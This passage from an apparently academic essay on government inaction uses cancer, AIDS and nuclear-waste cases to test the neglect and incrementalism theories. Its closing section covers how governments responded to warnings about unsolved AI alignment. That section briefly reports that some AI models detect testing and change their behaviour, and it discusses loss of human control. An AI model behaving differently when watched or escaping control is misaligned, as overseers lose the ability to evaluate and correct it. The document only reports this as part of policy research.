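Researchers study what governments do far more than what they leave undone. Inaction is hard to study partly because every government declines to do countless things every day. In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and 't Hart (2019) define policy inaction as an instance or pattern of not intervening on an issue within, or possibly within, a body's jurisdiction when plausible interventions did not take place. The body can be an official, an agency, a government or a network of organisations.

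To decide which alternatives were "plausible", the analyst discards extreme and unprecedented options and asks what a government could realistically have done. If welfare payments lose value because a government does not raise them with inflation, that is inaction, because it could realistically have raised them. The definition covers deliberate refusals as well as oversights, and one policy can combine action and inaction. For example, a government may retrain unemployed people but decline to subsidise employers who would hire them.

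McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five types:

- Calculated inaction: officials decide not to act, or not to act yet, perhaps because they want more evidence or expect a dispute to become easier to settle.
- Ideological inaction: officials believe the state should stay out. The nineteenth-century Dutch prime minister Thorbecke held that government had no role in shaping the arts.
- Imposed inaction: officials expect powerful opponents or a deadlocked institution to block them.
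- Reluctant inaction: officials accept that they lack the tools or resources to act.
- Inadvertent inaction: officials do not notice the problem, or do not see it as one. Before the attacks of September 2001, according to one study, the CIA was still thinking in Cold War terms and failed to act on the threat from al-Qaeda.

Most of these do not support the neglect hypothesis. A council that waits a month for laboratory results is delaying deliberately, which may be a sensible part of muddling through. The lack of a remedy cannot have deterred officials who never noticed the problem.

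The types are harder to separate in practice. In the Dutch province of Groningen, experts had established that gas extraction had severe effects, including earthquakes, but senior decision-makers felt no urgency until the extraction had done significant damage. Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026) point out in *Overlooking the obvious* that officials may ignore an issue on purpose because their organisation has filtered the information they see. They then cause harm they didn't intend through a decision they made deliberately. An official's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of which type a case belongs to.

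### Reluctant inaction

Reluctant inaction most closely matches the neglect hypothesis. McConnell and 't Hart list three reasons for it: too little money to fund effective policies, red tape, and a lack of policy tools shown to reduce the problem. Only the last reason concerns a problem without a known solution.

Doing nothing meets the definition of policy inaction only if a plausible intervention existed, so officials who did nothing because they thought they had no tools must have been wrong. Reluctant inaction therefore makes sense as a type only if officials and analysts can judge the options differently. The council may believe that nothing would work, while an outsider can point to a borehole beside the filling station that would at least narrow down the source. Lindblom's official would drill it, but an official who insists on a proven remedy would not. Reluctant inaction despite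 a cheap and useful next step is therefore strong evidence for the neglect hypothesis and against the incremental prediction.

However, it supports only the weaker version of the hypothesis. Officials who conclude that they have no tools have looked at the problem, so they did not ignore it altogether, but they stopped attending to it when they found nothing they trusted.

"Nothing works" is also a convenient excuse. A council that does not want to upset the factory could say it has no remedy, and its records would look the same as those of a council that really had none. One check is whether officials look for a remedy, since paying an engineer to search costs little. Another is whether they use a remedy once one appears. If a cheap filter comes on the market and the council does not buy it, the lack of a filter was probably not what held it back.

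### Why the first step may never come

In a 1990 book Lindblom compared public enlightenment to a train that makes all its stops but reaches each one late. He blamed inequality, conformity and poor competition among ideas. Atkinson also blames veto players, and draws on psychology to add that officials may take no step at all because people are attached to whatever they already have.

Most people refuse a coin toss that could cost them $10 unless they could win at least $30. Officials who feel losses this strongly may reject a change that would do more good than harm, because nearly every change takes something from somebody. People also tend to judge harm more leniently when it comes from doing nothing. Many parents would rather not vaccinate a child even if the disease carries a 10 in 10,000 risk of death and the vaccine a risk below 5 in 10,000. Accountability can make people more reluctant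 to act. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their decisions resisted releasing a drug that might have lethal side effects, even when its benefits outweighed its risks.

The town council faces similar incentives. If it shuts a well and the brewery lays off ten workers, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas nobody may ever connect a particular illness to the council's decision to leave the well open.

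Attachment to the status quo holds officials back even when a solution exists, as with the working vaccine in the example. A government that ignores an unsolved problem might therefore have ignored it even if a solution were known. To test the neglect hypothesis, a researcher needs to check whether governments neglect comparable problems with known solutions just as often. Atkinson acknowledges that extrapolating far from laboratory results may be dangerous, and also thinks accountability can make a small, low-risk change attractive. Small experiments may be one of the better ways to persuade officials to change anything.

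### Rules that stand still

Policy drift occurs when the rules stay the same while circumstances change, so that the policy does less than it used to. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson used the US federal minimum wage as an example in The American Prospect (2010). Congress sets it in dollars, and inflation erodes it unless Congress acts. After ten years of 3% inflation, a $10 minimum wage buys what $7.44 would have bought at the start.

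Drift can be hard to spot because nobody announces it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that researchers had mistaken drift in American social policy for stability because most programmes had survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s. But people's need for protection had changed, and programmes that stayed the same covered less of that need.

Suppose the town passes a by-law requiring monthly tests at its 12 wells, then drills 20 more over the next decade without amending it. The by-law now covers 12 of 32 wells. No councillor voted for less testing, and a researcher who counted only votes and budgets would report a stable policy. Drift can also be deliberate, since opponents of a law can let it decay without voting against it.

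### Placebo policies and the Drugs Tsar

Officials want the public to see a gesture, whereas neglect gives them little to show. In a 2020 article, McConnell called a measure a "placebo policy" if officials adopt it at least partly to show that they have a policy, instead of addressing the deeper causes. He linked placebos to "policy traps", in which people expect more from a government than it can deliver. A placebo is often the least risky way out, because denying the problem looks callous and a serious attempt to solve it may fail in public.

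Governments can also set these traps for themselves. Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* argues that politicians often push a defective proposal onto the agenda for electoral or ideological reasons, despite technical and legal doubts. They then have to satisfy voters, a legislative majority and the law at once. The paper's example is a road charge that the German government failed to introduce.

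McConnell's case was the British "Drugs Tsar". Tony Blair's government chose Keith Hellawell, a former chief constable of West Yorkshire, from about 250 candidates to be the UK's first Anti-Drugs Co-ordinator. When an MP asked what powers he would have, the minister Ann Taylor replied that Hellawell had taken up the post on 5 January as a special adviser and "therefore has no specific powers" (Hansard, 1998). He was to review existing work against drugs and then advise ministers on a new strategy.

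The ten-year strategy *Tackling drugs to build a better Britain* was published in April 1998, and Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later examined it. According to the States Assembly's *Home Affairs Select Committee report on government drugs policy key points*, the targets were criticised as "unrealistic and unworkable", and the strategy still needed baselines. Without a starting figure for drug use, nobody can tell whether it has fallen by the promised amount.

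Three years into the strategy, Hellawell admitted that cocaine use was rising and heroin addiction had spread, according to The Independent's *Keith Hellawell's unenviable task that ended in frustration*. A new home secretary, David Blunkett, moved him to a part-time role, and he resigned in 2002. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, reported that the government also dropped his targets and launched an updated strategy.

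A grand title without powers fits McConnell's idea well, but he used this one case to illustrate his framework, and it cannot show how common placebos are. Not all ineffective policies come from a wish to look busy. In *Tokenistic policies*, the Australian economist David Pannell describes a national policy against salinity, the build-up of salt in soil and water. Many people sincerely supported it, but few knew enough science and economics to see that it would achieve little. The policy had also evolved from earlier programmes, so a researcher looking only for continuity would have called it incremental.

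Placebo policies can also be large. *Punishment as Placebo* (2025), a law review article, argues that American mass incarceration has little relation to the crime rate and survives because of how the public perceives it. If that is right, one of the country's most expensive policies is partly a gesture. Cost, sincerity and continuity with earlier policy are therefore poor guides to whether a measure is a real step.

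### Several strategies at once

In 2022, Brian Head set out seven strategies that democratic leaders use on wicked problems. They may avoid or deny the problem, which for Head includes adopting placebo policies. They may impose a solution from the centre, often after presenting the problem as a security threat. They may also break off manageable pieces, rely on technical experts, adjust existing policy incrementally or work with the groups affected. The seventh strategy is long-term coping and prevention, which aims to stop the problem getting worse and to reduce its underlying causes.

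Head stressed that governments usually combine these strategies. To counter domestic terrorism, for example, they guard public places and run education programmes for groups that extremists might recruit. British drug policy in 1998 included a co-ordinator without powers, co-operation among professions and a long-term plan for prevention.

The question of whether a government is muddling through or making gestures may therefore have no single answer, so it is better to classify each measure separately. Head bases his list on observing what leaders do, but he does not count how often they use each strategy, so the list cannot show which of the two predictions is right more often.

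### Five tests of a small step

Lindblom recommended small steps because officials could try something, see the result and revise it. A measure that does not contribute to this cycle is not a step in his sense, however modest it is. Five tests follow from his reasoning:

1. The measure changes someone's conduct. A person or organisation that affects the problem, or could learn more about it, does something different as a result.
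2. It produces information, including information that could show it is failing.
3. Someone must review it. A named body has to consider the results by a set date and can change the measure.
4. A further step follows. Officials expand, amend or withdraw the measure in the light of what they learned.
5. The steps together keep pace with the problem.

The conduct test excludes requirements that officials can meet with paperwork alone. Hellawell told Kidd-Hewitt, in an interview in *Drug-buster*, that under the previous drugs strategy the police's contribution had been "simply to have a drugs strategy". Every force produced one. But the test is not enough, since prisons change people's conduct drastically whether or not they reduce crime.

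Information about a policy's problems is of little use unless someone has to respond to it. Van der Heijden and Kuipers report that lower-level officials in the Dutch tax authority had long noticed problems with how it detected childcare benefit fraud. Those at the top did not act, and the authority went on wrongly reclaiming thousands of euros from vulnerable families. It had the information but no review that forced a decision. The UK Drug Policy Commission, a research body, found in *How to make drug policy better* that the government rarely evaluated its drug strategies, and recommended that each one include a commitment to evaluation from the start.

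The further step after a small measure can be to withdraw it, because stopping a failed treatment is the kind of correction Lindblom had in mind. Renewing a measure every year without looking at its results does not count as a further step.

The pace test is meant to detect drift, and it can take years to apply. Suppose 40 private wells near the town need testing and the spreading solvent adds 30 more each year. One council tests 20 wells every year. Another tests 20 in the first year and raises the number by five each year. After two years their backlogs are similar, at 60 and 55 wells, but after seven years they are 110 and 5.

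A researcher can apply the first three tests on the day a government adopts a measure, but the last two only later. A new measure that passes the first three is provisionally a small step, and one that fails all three is a gesture. A measure that fails only the fifth test, on pace, is still a real step. Officials acted as incrementalism predicts, but the measure was not enough. For some poorly understood problems, nobody can measure how fast the problem is growing, so the result of the fifth test is "unknown".

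### A grant, a commission and a code

Research grants, expert commissions and voluntary codes are hard to classify because each can be a small step or a gesture, depending on details that announcements often leave out. Governments have used all three to respond to AI.

If the town pays a university to trace the solvent, the grant changes only what a few researchers do. That can be enough for an unsolved problem, because ignorance is what is holding the council back. Even a failed search produces information if the researchers report it. Grants more often fail because nobody has to review the results. The grant is a small step if the researchers must present their findings in June to the committee that sets the wells budget, but if the council merely mentions the grant in its annual report, nobody has to act on the findings. A council that keeps its worst well open "pending research" is using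 the study to delay a measure it could already take.

An expert commission usually changes no one's conduct directly, and may only summarise what specialists already know. It does better on the information test if it can order new samples or demand the factory's records, and on review if the council must answer each recommendation by a fixed date. The main worry is procrastination, since McConnell and 't Hart list continuing to search for information as one way people cope with the stress of responsibility. When it is appointed, a commission that will inform a decision may look just like one that will postpone it. A council that later appoints a second commission to answer the same question has failed the fourth test.

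A voluntary code may only describe what its signatories already do. Suppose ten filling stations promise to inspect their tanks every year, and nine of them were already doing so. The code has changed what at most one station does, and the owner of a leaking tank may have refused to sign. To judge the code's effect, the council would have to compare inspections before and after it, at stations that signed and stations that did not. A code passes the information test if signatories must publish their inspection results. It passes the review test if the council must examine those results after a year and can make inspections compulsory.

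### Can a gesture grow into a policy?

Defenders of gestures can reply that many serious policies had weak beginnings, and that an observer who dismisses them early will miss the start of something real. The record of Hellawell, an adviser without powers, gives this reply some support. The Independent's *Decline and fall of 'tsar' stripped of his power* credited him with the first real attempt at a long-term drugs strategy and with lobbying hard for treatment centres. It described his most important legacy as helping to bring about a big increase in drugs education in schools. The parliamentary committee also found that he had succeeded in bringing different professions together.

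This can happen when a gesture creates a paid advocate for the issue or gives critics a promise to quote. Hellawell, for example, reported directly to the prime minister. When he left the post and blamed the media for raising expectations too high, journalists remembered that officials had invited them to a spectacular launch of the strategy in London's West End.

Gestures can also take pressure off a government. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued that reassuring political language is a palliative that hides inequality and helps a regime keep its legitimacy. Creating an office can also shift blame away from ministers. Hellawell said friends had called his post a "no-win job", in which ministers would take the credit for success and he would lose his job for failure.

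Tracing successful policies back to their small beginnings cannot show which effect is stronger, because it leaves out the gestures that led nowhere. A researcher would have to start with the gestures and follow all of them forward. Suppose 100 towns appoint a water co-ordinator without powers and 30 of them later adopt real controls. If 35 out of 100 similar towns without a co-ordinator did the same, the gesture probably did not help.

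A measure that begins as a gesture should be recorded as one until it starts to change what people do or what officials know, even if it could become a small step. It should be reclassified only from the date the change begins. If the town's powerless co-ordinator persuades the council in the third year to test every well and review the results each spring, the small steps began in the third year.

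## How governments have handled problems without a known solution

Scholars have mostly used budgets to test the claim that governments proceed by small steps, because officials set a budget every year and publish the figures. These studies measure the size of changes but not the reasons for them, so they can test only part of Lindblom's account.

### Asking for a little more each year

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published a study of 56 non-defence agencies of the US government from 1947 to 1963. They supposed that officials had no time to reconsider every programme each year and relied on simple rules. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of what Congress gave it the year before, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request:

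request = *a* × last year's appropriation + a random amount

appropriation = *b* × this year's request + a random amount

If an agency always asks for 10% more than it last received and Congress always cuts the request by 5%, the budget grows by 4.5% a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Davis and his colleagues estimated the percentages separately for each agency. These rules fitted well, with correlations above 0.9 for most agencies.

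Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any growing budget resembles its own previous year. For example, a budget might go from $100 million to $104 million, $108 million, $162 million, $168 million, $175 million, $262 million and $272 million in successive years. It jumps by half twice in seven years, yet the correlation between each year's figure and the previous year's is 0.87.

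Davis and his colleagues did notice the jumps in budgets. According to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the 1966 study reported two kinds of departure from the rules. In "deviant cases" officials briefly set a rule aside, and at "shift points" they adopted a new one. But Davis and his colleagues left both out of their model and drew their conclusions from the calmer years. In 1974 they added that the budget process does respond to social and economic needs, but only after enough pressure has built up to cause an abrupt change.

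### Many tiny changes and a few enormous ones

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policymaking follows a pattern of punctuated change, in which rare, very large changes interrupt long periods of small ones. To test this on budgets, they and James True calculated how much each of 60 categories of US federal spending changed every year from 1947 to 2003, after adjusting for inflation.

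They compared the results with a normal distribution, or bell curve. If officials weighed many separate pieces of news each year and adjusted spending in proportion, the upward and downward pressures would partly cancel out, so most changes would be modest and very large ones would almost never happen. For example, if yearly changes followed a bell curve with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a rise of 50% or more would occur about once in 770,000 cases.

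The actual distribution of yearly budget changes had a tall, thin peak of tiny changes, too few moderate changes and far too many very large ones. Researchers measure this shape with a statistic called L-kurtosis. For any four yearly changes, they take the gap between the largest and the smallest and subtract three times the gap between the middle two. They average this difference over all possible sets of four, then divide by a measure of how spread out the changes are so that they can compare volatile budgets with stable ones. For changes of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, the outer gap and three times the inner gap are both 3, so the L-kurtosis is zero. For changes of 0%, 2%, 3% and 45%, the outer gap is 45 and three times the inner gap is still 3, which gives an L-kurtosis of about 0.93. A normal distribution scores about 0.12.

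Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues applied the method to several Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). Statistical tests ruled out a normal distribution for all twelve of their sets of budget figures. The largest one-year increase was 48% in one set and 976% in another. Very large percentage increases usually come from small categories, so not all of them reflect major national decisions. A programme that grows from $1 million to $10 million, for example, has risen by 900%.

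Institutions made less difference than one might expect. In *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010) compared the United States with Denmark, a small parliamentary democracy. The two countries scored 0.49 and 0.43, and both had about three times as many small spending changes as a normal distribution would produce.

The national scores hide large differences between kinds of spending. Between 1971 and 2003, Danish education spending scored 0.03 and American transport spending 0.64. Categories that were relatively jumpy in one country, such as agriculture and defence, also tended to be jumpy in the other. Breunig and colleagues suspected that something about each policy area explained this, such as how its interest groups are organised or how much the public cares, but they could not tell what from their data.

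L-kurtosis has critics too. Fatke notes in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the statistic conveniently detects an excess of extreme changes but does not show which mathematical curve fits them best. That matters for the claim to have found a "law". Workman and Thomas (2024) report a wider debate about whether the statistic matches the features the theory describes. Neither objection supports the idea that budgets change only a little each year.

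### What the budget studies do to the incremental prediction

The studies support only part of Lindblom's description. Most budgets barely change in most years, as incrementalists said, but large changes are too common to dismiss as exceptions. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that incrementalism failed because it had no theory of how governments process information. In their account, officials cannot consider every subject at once, so they leave most subjects to specialists, ignore signs of trouble for years, and then overreact when a subject finally gets their attention.

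This explanation also changes how small changes should be interpreted. A budget may rise by 2% because officials tried something, looked at the results and decided on a modest adjustment, or because nobody senior looked at it. Jones thinks the second is typical, and that small changes are the rule while most people in power pay a programme little attention. If so, much of the evidence for incrementalism reflects neglect.

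Procedures cause part of the delay. Congress can hold a hearing fairly easily, but it needs several majorities to pass a law. Baumgartner and colleagues report that hearings, newspaper coverage and newly introduced bills follow a pattern closer to the normal distribution than laws and budgets do. Pressure builds until it is strong enough to overcome the procedural barriers, and policy then changes suddenly.

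The normal distribution may be an unfair standard for some problems. An epidemic or a war arrives suddenly, so a proportionate response would require a sudden rise in spending. The comparison with hearings partly answers this objection, because hearings respond to the same events and vary less than spending does, but it does not show how large a particular response should have been.

American crime policy shows that governments can make large changes without a known solution. Street crime was one of Rittel and Webber's main examples of a wicked problem, and nobody in the 1960s had a reliable way to reduce it. Yet Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues trace the change to a few years in which press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together while riots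 broke out in cities.

No budget study appears to have compared problems that had a known solution with problems that had none. The closest is probably *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2017), which found that extreme spending changes were more likely in more complex policy areas, and that governments with greater institutional capacity had more stable budgets. But it measured the complexity of the institutions around a policy area, and a complex area can have well-understood remedies. For example, a national pension system is complicated to run, but officials know how to pay pensions.

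Case studies can at least show what governments did when they knew they had no remedy. The American responses to cancer, AIDS and nuclear waste all began before anyone had a proven solution, and they went very differently.

### The National Cancer Act of 1971

In 1971 doctors could cure some cancers with surgery or radiation, and drugs had begun to work against childhood leukaemia, but nobody had a general cure. Campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker argued that one was within reach. In December 1969 they bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and compared the task with splitting the atom and landing on the moon.

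Many scientists objected to the comparison because researchers did not yet understand how cancer started. The biologist Sol Spiegelman said that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

The US Senate voted 79 to 1 to create a separate cancer agency, but the House preferred to keep the work inside the National Institutes of Health. Under the compromise that President Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, the National Cancer Institute stayed where it was but sent its budget request directly to the president, and a three-member panel would monitor the programme and report to him. The act authorised up to $1.59 billion over three years, including money for 15 new research centres and for cancer control programmes. The institute's funding rose from about $233 million in 1971 to $379 million in 1972 and about $692 million in 1975, more than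 double the 1971 level after inflation.

This large step contradicts the version of the neglect hypothesis in which officials ignore problems that nobody can solve. It fits Kingdon's own account better, because the campaigners had a proposal ready when a willing president appeared. They proposed a research programme, which Congress could adopt without anyone having a cure. But they promised more than the science could support, which may be why so many politicians voted for the programme.

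The National Cancer Act of 1971 was a large step, but it was easier to revise than a moon landing. The National Cancer Institute spent most of the money on research grants and contracts, which it could redirect as results came in. The act also told the institute to collect and publish data on the disease, and in 1973 it began a permanent register of cancer cases and survival in selected regions. In 1986 the researchers John Bailar and Elaine Smith used national death rates to argue that the effort had largely failed and should shift from treatment towards prevention.

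The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It then fell by about a third over the next three decades, as fewer people smoked and doctors got better at finding and treating tumours. The act's contribution is hard to estimate, because researchers would have made some of the discoveries without it. It failed to produce the quick cure campaigners had hoped for, but did much better as a way of paying for a long search.

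### AIDS, 1981 to 1987

On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control reported a rare pneumonia in five young gay men in Los Angeles. Nobody knew the cause. French researchers isolated the virus in 1983, and American researchers confirmed its role in 1984. The government licensed a blood test in March 1985. Doctors had no treatment for the disease itself until the government approved the first drug, AZT, in March 1987, almost six years after the first report.

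Early in the AIDS epidemic, government doctors in the United States took small steps, such as setting up a system for reporting cases and investigating how the disease spread. In March 1983, before anyone had proved that a virus caused AIDS, the Public Health Service asked people at high risk to stop giving blood. This was a good example of muddling through, because the doctors acted on a partial explanation and could tighten or drop the advice as they learned more.

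Money and political attention came more slowly. The Public Health Service's spending on AIDS, in round figures, was:

| Financial year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 6 |
| 1983 | 29 |
| 1984 | 61 |
| 1985 | 109 |
| 1986 | 234 |
| 1987 | 502 |

Congress drove much of this growth in AIDS funding, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1985 that the administration had not initiated the increases. President Ronald Reagan first discussed AIDS in public in September 1985, in answer to a reporter's question, and gave his first major speech on it in May 1987. Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, had called the disease her department's top priority in 1983, though the sums involved suggest that her statement was largely symbolic.

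The government had responded much faster to swine flu than to AIDS. In early 1976 an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier. Within about three months President Gerald Ford had proposed vaccinating the whole country and Congress had approved $135 million to do it. That is more than the Public Health Service spent on AIDS from 1982 to 1984, by which time AIDS had killed more than 3,000 Americans. The neglect hypothesis predicts this contrast, because officials knew how to make a flu vaccine.

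The comparison between flu and AIDS is imperfect because flu threatened every voter, while the first people known to have AIDS were mostly gay men and people who injected drugs, whom many politicians did not want to be seen helping. Prejudice could explain the delay even if the lack of a cure played no part. Spending on AIDS also doubled in 1986, before any treatment was available. By then the film star Rock Hudson had died of AIDS, and the blood test had given officials something practical to do.

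After 1983 the US government sharply increased its AIDS spending, but only about as fast as reported cases grew. Doctors had reported about 3,000 cases by the end of 1983 and about 50,000 by the end of 1987, and in both years the government spent roughly $10,000 for each case reported so far. Reported cases understated the problem, because people usually carried the virus for years before they fell ill. In 1986 government scientists estimated that between 1 million and 1.5 million Americans already had it. Officials who raised the budget in line with reported cases were responding to infections from years before.

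No single label covers the whole period. The White House neglected AIDS, while government doctors and Congress took small steps that became large ones. Neither the neglect nor the response is visible in broader budget figures. American health spending scored only 0.08 in the comparison by Breunig and colleagues, which makes it smoother than a normal distribution, although the AIDS budget within it was doubling almost every year.

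### Nuclear waste

Used fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying such waste deep underground, preferably in salt. The Atomic Energy Commission chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 and abandoned it two years later, partly because water could get in through earlier drill holes.

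Congress then tried to settle the matter with a comprehensive plan. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which Reagan signed in January 1983, the Department of Energy would study several sites, choose among them on scientific grounds, and start taking the waste by 31 January 1998. Nuclear power companies would pay a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor. The plan resembles the comprehensive method that Lindblom thought nobody could carry out.

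The plan lasted less than five years in its original form. States resisted, costs rose, and in December 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's politicians fought the choice for decades. Congress overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, and the department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration stopped the project in 2010. By then the government had spent about $15 billion on the site. No permanent repository for this waste has opened in the United States.

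Most specialists accepted deep burial of nuclear waste in principle, so the main obstacle at Yucca Mountain was the lack of an agreed solution. The technical questions were also hard. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency required the Department of Energy to show that the site would protect people for a million years, and no trial could produce a result in time to guide the decision.

American power companies have kept their spent nuclear fuel at the reactor sites. They cooled it in pools beside the reactors and in 1986 began moving older fuel into dry casks of steel and concrete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses this storage for fixed terms, inspects it and reviews it before renewing a license. About 90,000 tonnes now sit at more than 70 sites, and the total grows by about 2,000 tonnes a year. Because the government missed its 1998 deadline to start taking the fuel, it has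 paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages.

Burying nuclear waste was a large step that stalled, and small steps that nobody had intended as the policy took its place. The storage casks do well on most of the tests for telling a small step from a gesture. They keep the waste contained, inspectors can find faults, and operators can move the fuel if something better comes along. They have kept pace with the waste, though they don't get rid of it. Burial would be much harder to reverse, so storage may have been the wiser choice while people still disagreed.

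Another drawback of the arrangement, besides the damages, is that no politician has to make the unpopular choice of a site as long as the casks are safe. A future government will inherit the fuel and the duty to replace the casks as they age. Since 2010 the government has made little progress on a permanent site, which can fairly be called neglect.

### The cases that leave no records

Three cases can illustrate the two predictions but cannot test them. All are American, and all became famous because the government eventually did something. Each also had influential or determined advocates. Lasker had money and friends in Congress, gay activists organised under the pressure of an epidemic, and power companies wanted the government to take their waste. The government might have responded differently to a problem that affects scattered people who do not know they are at risk.

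Historians find cases through laws, hearings and budgets, which are unlikely to mention a completely neglected problem. This can bias their conclusions severely. If specialists warned a government about 100 unsolved problems, and officials ignored 80 and took some action on the other 20, a researcher who chose cases from the laws passed would find action every time. The researcher would conclude that the neglect hypothesis was wrong, although it was right about 80 of the 100 problems.

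Budget studies also miss problems on which a government has never spent anything. Such a problem has no budget line, so it cannot add to the peak of tiny changes in the distribution of budget changes. When officials create a line, the first percentage increase cannot be calculated because the starting amount is zero, so Breunig and colleagues had to leave such cases out. Their data can show how spending changes once it exists, but not how many problems never received any.

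Researchers could avoid this by collecting old reports in which scientists or officials described a serious problem, with or without a remedy, and tracing what happened to each problem over the next twenty years. This method would still miss problems that no one wrote down, but it would replace the three cases here with a sample that includes failures to act.

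## What governments told that AI alignment is unsolved have done

Historians know about the cancer, AIDS and nuclear waste cases because governments eventually acted on them. With AI alignment, governments commissioned a written warning before most of them had adopted any policy, so a researcher can start with the warning and look for a response or the lack of one. But alignment is only one problem, and few unsolved problems get as much publicity.

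### Predictions that could fail

The neglect hypothesis predicts that governments will put little money, staff or law into alignment, even while AI in general gets plenty of attention. The fairest way to judge whether spending on alignment is low is to compare it with what the same government spends on AI dangers it already knows how to reduce. A lasting programme or a legal duty aimed at alignment would refute the claim that officials ignore unsolved problems altogether. If these measures survived and grew, they would also refute the weaker claim that officials soon stop attending to such problems.

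Incrementalism predicts that officials will use familiar instruments, such as tests, reporting rules and research grants. They will aim these at harms people can already see, spread them across many bodies and revise them often. The prediction fails if governments do nothing, commit to one large plan, or take small steps and never revise them.

If governments are adopting symbolic policies, most of their actions should be declarations, summits and offices that impose no obligations. A duty backed by a fine would be evidence against this. If policy follows a pattern of punctuated change, governments should take small measures for years, then suddenly take a large one after an incident. Three years of evidence cannot refute this theory, because it leaves open how bad an incident must be and how long pressure takes to build. A serious incident followed by several months without a large measure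 would be weak evidence against it.

Researchers also have to check the purpose of each measure, because most AI policy has nothing to do with alignment. A workable rule is to count a measure if it pays for research on keeping AI systems under their developers' control, or if it requires someone to find out or report whether a system has deceived its developers or escaped their control. Limits on chip exports, rules on chatbots for children and defences against hackers may be good policy, but they do not meet this description.

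### What experts told governments

In November 2023 the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They accepted that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration was not binding, but the countries at the summit also asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

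The first International AI Safety Report, published by Bengio's group in January 2025, found that developers had made progress in training models to behave more safely, but that no method reliably prevented even plainly unsafe output. It reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the chance modest but the harm so severe that it deserved attention.

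The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, so few large governments could claim not to have been told. CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, reports that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. One reason, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The headline of *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology publisher heise, described existing safety practices as insufficient.

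Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations because their job was to assemble evidence. They had also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

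*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) sets out a research agenda that includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A government could therefore fund research on the problem, as Congress did for cancer in 1971.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's AI testing and research body, sent a warning letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Institute had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the letter as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

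Experts agreed that nobody had a reliable way to keep a much more capable system under control, but they disagreed about how likely a disaster was. Officials could therefore cite expert opinion as a reason either to act or to wait. The House of Lords Library, which writes research briefings for members of the upper house, says uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents is a difficulty for policymakers.

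### Britain's institute and its grants

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively. The Institute would supply evidence first, and rules might follow. This sequence resembles Lindblom's incrementalism, except that Lindblom did not expect governments to understand a problem before acting on it.

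The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its research includes risks from AI systems that act on their own, as well as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and criminal misuse.

Its clearest step on alignment is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities, including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total had reached £27 million, and the Institute had announced the first 60 grants. The British government contributed only part of the total.

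ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme with an initial budget of £59 million. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

These programmes show that governments do act on alignment even though nobody has solved it. The sums are modest beside Britain's spending on other AI risks. In October 2026 the government announced about £600 million, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The biggest share went to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Together, those two items are about six times the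 Alignment Project's total.

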